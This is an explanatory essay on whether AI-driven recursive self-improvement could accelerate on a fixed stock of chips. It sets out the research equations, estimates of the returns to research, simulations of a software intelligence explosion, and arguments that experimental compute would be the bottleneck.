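# Whether compute limits would stop AI self-improvement, and what a plateau would look like

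## What self-sustaining AI improvement means and where compute enters it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists early, small-scale cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 researchers used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. AI companies now use their models to write code for the next models and to run experiments. As models improve, they do more of this work, which leads to further improvements.

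Whether this feedback could make progress speed up by itself depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder, if at all, the next one is to find. Finding it also takes computation, which depends on supplies of chips and electricity that take time to expand.

### Good's argument and the step it skips

The argument for an acceleration goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

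The premise does not fully support the conclusion, because each machine may improve on the last by a smaller margin or take longer to do so. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would design a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

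Chess has served as evidence that returns shrink in this way. In January 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published an analysis of more than thirty years of computer chess. Computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing skill, had risen in a nearly straight line. If machine design is like chess, self-improvement would produce growth barely faster than linear.

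How fast chess programs appear to have improved depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has a similar weakness, since it can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic rescaling of it. The chess record therefore counts against Good's "unquestionably", but it cannot settle how strong the returns are. Economists who model the problem now mostly avoid this difficulty by tracking the amount of computation that a given result requires, which has a natural unit.

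### Six terms that come apart

Writers use the terms in this subject loosely. Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and remarked that few people, if any, find literally infinite progress plausible. Some authors use "recursive self-improvement" only for research that AI has fully automated, while Ord uses it for everything from minor assistance upwards. The definitions below are narrow because they distinguish developments that can happen without one another.

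| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate of AI progress keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers |
| Singularity | A growth curve goes to infinity at a finite date |
| Fast take-off | Years of AI progress at today's pace happen within months or less |
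| Bounded take-off | Progress speeds up by a limited amount or for a limited time, then slows or levels off |
| Plateau | Frontier capability stops rising, or rises only as fast as some scarce input |

Self-sustaining acceleration need not be fast. If AI capability took twenty years to double and each later doubling took 95% as long as the one before, progress would accelerate for centuries before anything dramatic happened. A fast take-off also doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times faster, which would deliver a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the growth curve. Growth can also eventually exceed every exponential without reaching a singularity.

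A bounded take-off can still include a period of real self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the strength of the feedback is not fixed, so acceleration at one moment does not imply that it will continue forever.

### One turn of the loop

A laboratory that has just finished a model can run many copies of it as research workers, which propose changes to the training method and write the code for them. This takes research inference compute, the computation a laboratory uses to run AI systems that do research. More of this compute gives the laboratory more AI labour.

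Many of the proposals will not work, and it is hard to tell which by reading them. The laboratory has to use experimental compute to test them, typically by training smaller models with and without each change and comparing the results.

The changes that pass increase algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By one simple measure they offer, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The laboratory then applies the better method in a full-scale run, which uses training compute and produces a new model that can help with the research.

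Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many, so software progress can substitute for hardware. This works better in some parts of the loop than in others. An algorithmic gain lets the same chips train a better model, and often run more copies of it, but an experiment that has to resemble a full-scale training run may still need a lot of compute. A fixed stock of chips also has to be divided between training, running models and experiments, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips to test their ideas.

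### The research equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

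The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may work on the same idea or get in each other's way, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by only 41%.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β were zero, a constant workforce would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in every case it examined. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the equation, this means L had to rise more than eighteenfold to keep A growing at the same rate.

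Human researchers are slow to multiply. Copies of a model are not, and that changes the mathematics. Suppose AI does all the research, and write C for the computation that runs it. If algorithmic progress makes the AI researchers cheaper to run in step with A, the labour they supply is L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δ · C^λ is a constant, k, and the two powers of A combine:

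dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Whether growth accelerates depends on the growth exponent p. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so the acceleration sustains itself. When p equals 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. When p is below 1, A keeps growing but its growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues get the same threshold by adding up feedback paths. Existing technology affects new research directly, with strength 1 − β, and through the AI workforce, with strength λ in this simple case. If ideas get harder to find, the direct path is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, so the AI workforce has to make up the difference.

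The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio r = λ/β does, so the threshold can also be stated in terms of r. This ratio measures the returns to research effort, and the debate over software-driven acceleration depends heavily on estimates of it. Some papers, including Ord's, instead use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so confusing them doesn't affect whether the threshold is met, but it can badly distort a forecast. For example, if λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.1. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the curve reaches infinity after about fifteen years, but a reader who mistakes the ratio for the exponent would calculate about three and a half.

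The derivation has no term for experimental compute, so it assumes that AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. It also assumes full automation, whereas a mixed workforce still depends partly on people. And because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour of a given quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and thinks it is something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Leaving out experimental compute, however, tends to overstate growth, and it is the more serious omission when asking whether chips would limit self-improvement.

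### What a change in doubling time does

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. This corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.32. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, p is about 0.68 and the total time grows without limit.

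| Doublings completed | Increase in A | Months, each doubling 80% as long | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 25% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32× | 40 | 60 | 98 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 54 | 120 | 399 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 59 | 240 | 4,115 |

In the accelerating case, the first five doublings take more than three years and look unremarkable for much of that time. The ten doublings from a thousandfold to a millionfold take less than six months, and the twentieth takes about five days. No laboratory trains and tests a new generation of models in five days, so growth would fall behind the curve long before the sixtieth month. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite. Those who use such models claim that the curve may fit for a while, and even a short period of such growth can bring a very large increase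 in capability.

### From exponential to S-curve

The simplest way to represent a limit is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate when A is far below it. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate falls to half of g when A reaches half the ceiling, and to a tenth of g at 90% of the ceiling. The curve is S-shaped. It steepens until the halfway point, where the absolute increase per month is greatest, and then flattens.

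If A starts at 1% of the ceiling and at first doubles about every 12 months, it takes roughly six and a half years to reach the halfway point and as long again to reach 99%. At the start, the growth rate is only 1% below what it would be with no ceiling, and measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference. Early exponential growth is therefore almost no help in estimating where the ceiling lies. The same is true of faster-than-exponential growth. When Ord adds a similar damping term to his accelerating equations, the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

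Diminishing returns alone do not produce such a ceiling. With p = 0.5, A grows as the square of time, so its percentage growth rate falls but A never stops growing. If the stock of chips also grows, the research equation allows A to grow steadily at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of the chips. With r = 0.5, algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as computing power. This is a plateau in the wider sense that progress continues at a pace determined by the supply of hardware.

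### Earlier models ran the loop through hardware

The threshold at p = 1 predates the recent economics literature. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that machines would one day join the community of computer scientists, and that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of that community. At the time, the computing power a dollar bought was doubling about every four years, so it would double about every two years once machines had doubled the size of the community.

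Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much AI capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold. Solomonoff wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that hundredfold growth within the eleven years seemed very likely.

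The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity" for the idea. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which offered no equations, he argued that greater-than-human minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the trend in computer hardware.

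In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled computers that produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. Progress was exponential when their total power grew in proportion to knowledge, but became infinite at a finite date, a singularity, when power grew as the square of knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it comes later as the exponent approaches 1. It takes 5 units of time with an exponent of 1.2 and 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

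The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the singularity, was more cautious about the mathematics. In his 2001 model, computing resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge, while knowledge grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Sandberg objected that Kurzweil gave no clear reason why growing knowledge should not speed up the growth of computing resources; with any such feedback, the model would have a singularity.

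Solomonoff and Moravec both assumed that AI would improve the machines it ran on. Recent models of AI self-improvement more often hold the chips fixed and consider only software improvements, because a new algorithm can spread in days while a new chip factory takes years. Some researchers think better algorithms alone could dramatically accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, which is known as a software intelligence explosion. Others think a fixed stock of chips would stall the acceleration, because experiments and training runs need computation that no amount of AI labour can replace. Still others expect AI to expand its own hardware by improving chips, building factories and power plants, and earning the money to pay for them.

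## The case that software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that an intelligence explosion might not need better chips, because better software could make AI far more capable on the chips that already exist. Sceptics often argue that AI could not design and build better chips fast enough to keep an explosion going. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, Eth and Davidson argue, a laboratory can run many more AI researchers than it could ever employ human ones, so progress jumps. Progress then keeps accelerating if the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

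A year earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had brought the idea to a wide audience. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from preliminary evidence that software alone could drive such an explosion. The paper's 22 authors include prominent figures in the field, such as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper does not independently confirm their earlier case.

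### Why software comes first

Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect the feedback to run through software first. AI systems are improving quickly at AI research, which is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. A laboratory can also use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to arrive.

Software here includes the training algorithm, training data, fine-tuning after the main training run, prompts, and scaffolding, which is code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Laboratories can change many of these without training a new model from scratch. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least in a particular domain.

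This breadth makes the current pace of software progress hard to measure. Eth and Davidson use one estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, but it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Another estimate is that the cost of running a model of a given ability halves every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of six months. The choice matters because halving the time to the first doubling also halves the forecast length of a software intelligence explosion.

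### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run on the chips it already has. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word that a language model generates. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

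10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ today. Chan and colleagues allow the number of tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as experts will need about as much compute to run as today's weaker systems. Eth and Davidson consider a less favourable case, in which the first such system has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though they expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards. The 20 million figure also assumes that the company reserves none of its token-generating capacity for paying customers.

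This workforce could grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for the whole fall, the same chips could support a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so it would take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

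Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce would matter because they think progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. This doesn't establish that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up by as much, since they would have to share the same chips for their experiments, while a smaller workforce could leave some chips idle.

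### When the feedback fizzles

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what determines whether software progress accelerates or slows. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers reduce the compute each AI researcher needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one version, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many.

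| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the growing workforce cannot keep up, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last (r ≈ 0.6). If the number rises by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and the whole infinite series takes eight months (r ≈ 1.7). The dividing line is r = 1, where the number of papers needed exactly doubles and every doubling takes the same time.

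Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation cuts software's doubling time to one month. With r = 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. This growth would occur on a fixed stock of chips, with systems that can already do all AI research.

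### Estimating r from the history of AI research

Under the research equation, two growth rates are enough to estimate r. If efficiency A grows at a steady rate, the quantity L^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant. This means that λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

If efficiency doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5.

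Eth and Davidson rely on estimates of this kind from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for training image recognition systems was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out most of the gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding and new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for constant hardware, so their best guess includes values above and below the threshold.

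Chan and colleagues use newer estimates, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and compared its growth with the growth in training efficiency. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), but includes values below 1 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71).

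Counting authors is a crude way to measure research labour. Work on language models draws on ideas from computer vision and other fields, so a narrow definition of the field misses some of the effort, while a broad one counts people whose work had no effect. Chan and colleagues note that this error distorts r only if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest. They also acknowledge that the figures measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently models run. The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when compute was growing quickly.

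The estimates therefore make acceleration plausible, and more likely than not for language models. This assumes that what held for human researchers with a growing supply of chips also holds for AI researchers with a fixed supply.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.

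Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and take 4.5 months for the first, based on the recent pace of software progress. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

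At that point, software would advance as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year. Chan and colleagues note that this assumes r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress.

The example is cautious in that it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump from suddenly having millions of researchers. But it counts only software progress, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from more compute. If software accounts for half of that progress, as some forecasters assume, then software progress at ten times today's pace with no growth in compute would make overall AI progress only five times faster.

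The estimate of λ, 1.40, is a bigger problem, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. The usual theory rules this out, because duplicated effort keeps λ at or below 1. The estimate is probably this high because the data do not contain enough information to estimate λ and β separately. Two average growth rates are enough to estimate their ratio, r, but very different pairs of λ and β can have the same ratio. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

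The first row of the table below is Chan and colleagues' example. The other two rows are recalculations with the same r and first doubling time, but with values of λ that the theory allows.

| λ | β | Each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Increase in A | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 9 | about 500× | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | about 4,000× | 23 |
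| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 24 | about 17 million× | 44 |

With λ = 0.5 and the same returns to research effort, the same speed-up takes about 44 months. Progress still accelerates, but slowly enough for laboratories to install many more chips. Efficiency (A) would also have to rise 17-million-fold rather than 500-fold, which is much harder to believe, and r would have to stay high throughout.

### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

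A fuller forecast needs the size of the initial jump and a limit on how good software can get. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes both. Its simulation begins when a company's AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's research labour then rises 900-fold while its compute stays constant, and no one pauses the work for safety checks.

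In their model, research effort is the product of labour and experimental compute, each raised to the power 0.5, so extra labour can partly make up for missing compute however scarce compute becomes. Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
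| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last parameter is λ multiplied by labour's share of 0.5. With λ = 0.6 it comes to 0.3, so doubling the workforce makes progress only 23% faster. Their r includes the same discount for fixed compute.

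They report the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software, so achieving three years of AI progress in one year with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of AI progress | Probability it takes a year or less | Probability it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
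| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from the language model GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get to its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden doubt that 30 years of progress could happen in one year without a major change in how AI works. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its exact numbers.

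Two variants give similar results. Training runs would have to get shorter as progress accelerated, so in one variant the company uses part of its efficiency gains to train faster. This changes the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI gradually takes over research during five years of growing compute, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the chance rises because they assumed higher returns and more distant limits there.

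### How much depends on judgement

Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r by starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it five times.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training produces more capable researchers, not only cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
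| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI fully automates research | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same calculation would give 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate, which leaves out capability gains, is between 1 and 2, but it also leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

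They allow for this uncertainty with a range from a third of the median to three times the median, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, which is why they think software progress would probably accelerate after the initial jump. The 58% comes from the range they chose, not from the simulation.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is even thinner. When five AI researchers were asked directly about this level of automation, their answers implied software progress about 10 times faster. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain implied progress 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's own economic model gives a factor of 15. They choose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may make the easier improvements before AI reaches this level of automation.

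This jump matters more than the feedback when the parameters take their median values. Recalculating with all four at their medians gives a little over three years of AI progress in the first year. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, climbs to about 9.3 times within roughly three months, and then slows. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs, but it adds only about a sixth to the initial speed-up from automation. If the initial speed-up is 2 instead of 8 and the other parameters stay at their medians, the first year brings about one ordinary year of AI progress.

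Feedback therefore produces dramatic acceleration only in the more favourable part of the range, where r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away. The more likely result, three years of progress in one year, depends mainly on how much abundant AI labour can achieve with the experimental compute available on the first day.

### How far software could improve

No software could make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert, so r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that point is by comparing AI training with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, it performs about 10^24 in thirty years. They suppose that the first AI to fully automate research takes 10^28 calculations to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then cut the calculations needed by a factor of 10,000. They allow for a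 factor anywhere from 100 to a million.

Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than human learning an AI could do. The largest potential gain comes from more data. The brain has far too little experience for its number of connections, judged by the rule that laboratories use to balance a language model's size against its training data. They put the possible gain from fixing this at between 10-fold and 100,000-fold. There is also room for improvement because people spend only part of their lives studying what their job requires, evolution had to build brains within physical constraints, and human teams have to communicate through language. Combining several such factors, they conclude that efficiency could improve a further 10^4 to 10^10 times beyond human learning.

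In total, this leaves room for software to improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. At the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden call the estimate a massive remaining uncertainty. It far exceeds the gains in the historical evidence they cite, which shows training efficiency improving about a hundredfold over three years and includes no examples of much larger gains. The rule for balancing data and model size also comes from experiments on language models and may not apply to brains at all.

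Even distant limits can affect progress early. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. If r declines the same way in Chan and colleagues' example, with the limit at Davidson and Houlden's median distance of 44 doublings, progress never reaches ten times its starting pace. It peaks at about seven times that pace with λ = 1.40, and at about twice that pace with λ = 0.5. But the steady decline is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden note that r might stay high until software is close to its limits, or fall much sooner because further improvements require experiments too large for the available chips.

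Data could run short before software reaches any such limit. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Labs already get around this in mathematics and coding by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research also suits this method, because an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. Improvement might lag in fields such as biology, where feedback comes slowly from the physical world. A software intelligence explosion would therefore most likely begin with AI's ability to do AI research and spread unevenly to other skills.

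### Coding, research taste and compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has predicted faster progress by a different method. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, sets out a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next through software improvements alone, and how much AI at that stage would speed them up. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the median forecast amounted to six years of AI progress in eight months, and their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

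The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives compute a more explicit role. In the model, automated programmers can write and run experiments faster, but even an infinite supply of coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201. Another parameter sets how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experimental compute.

To go beyond that limit on the same chips, AI has to get better at what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. A researcher with better taste learns more from each unit of compute. The model's forecast of the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, and there is little direct evidence about this.

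METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has tested how much depends on such assumptions. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces it with a model that has 8. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the simpler model's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. So extremely powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even without fully automated coding or superhuman taste, but the forecast depends on a growing supply of chips.

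## The case that a fixed stock of chips would stall the acceleration

Sceptics reject the assumption in Davidson and Houlden's simulation that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, however scarce compute becomes. They argue that twenty million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on the machines that a few thousand people use now. Once the researchers had made each test as informative as possible, more thinking would add little. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each advance would need more tests than the last. Progress would jump when the AI workforce arrived and then slow down.

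AI companies also regard compute as a constraint. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were writing code and running experiments faster. It called compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

### The evidence for a bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI have developed this objection in most detail. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents several of the estimates of r that Eth and Davidson use in the case for a software intelligence explosion. It warns that these estimates overstate the case for acceleration if researchers need experiments that take nearly as much compute even with better software. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms.

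Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes further, calling an explosion driven by software alone unlikely by default. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have also automated large parts of research in many fields without dramatically accelerating it.

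Neither observation is decisive. More money and talent going into AI could have raised both growth rates without one causing the other. The record of partial automation shows that research tasks depend on one another, but Epoch AI concedes that this record does not directly measure how much research depends on experiments. Epoch AI also describes all its evidence as low-quality.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch, gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He doubted this would happen because experimental compute and data would be in short supply, and because he expected a researcher's job to be harder to automate than it looks. He thought these arguments were not very strong, and that if they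 failed, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not.

### Thorstad's broader objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts, on more general grounds, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

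Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from using up the easiest discoveries and not from researchers' weaknesses. The research equation already includes this effect as the exponent β. The objection therefore counts against Good's original argument more than against models in which the AI workforce has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

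Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacities behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. Ord's point about the Elo scale applies to at least chess and Go, whose ratings are logarithmic. A fourth objection is that physical limits and scarce resources eventually stop any rapid growth, as is now happening with the shrinking of transistors.

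The remaining objection is that running experiments could be a bottleneck, because it might not speed up even if the rest of research does. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible" in his working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version (Thorstad 2024). He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously slow research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His objections are therefore compatible with a bounded take-off. The bottleneck argument needs numbers to show how large a take-off could be on a fixed stock of chips.

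### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is experimental compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets the relative importance of labour, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other.

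The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Y = L^α · K^(1−α), the form that Davidson and Houlden assume. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output. Thorstad's example corresponds to ρ = −1 with α = 0.9.

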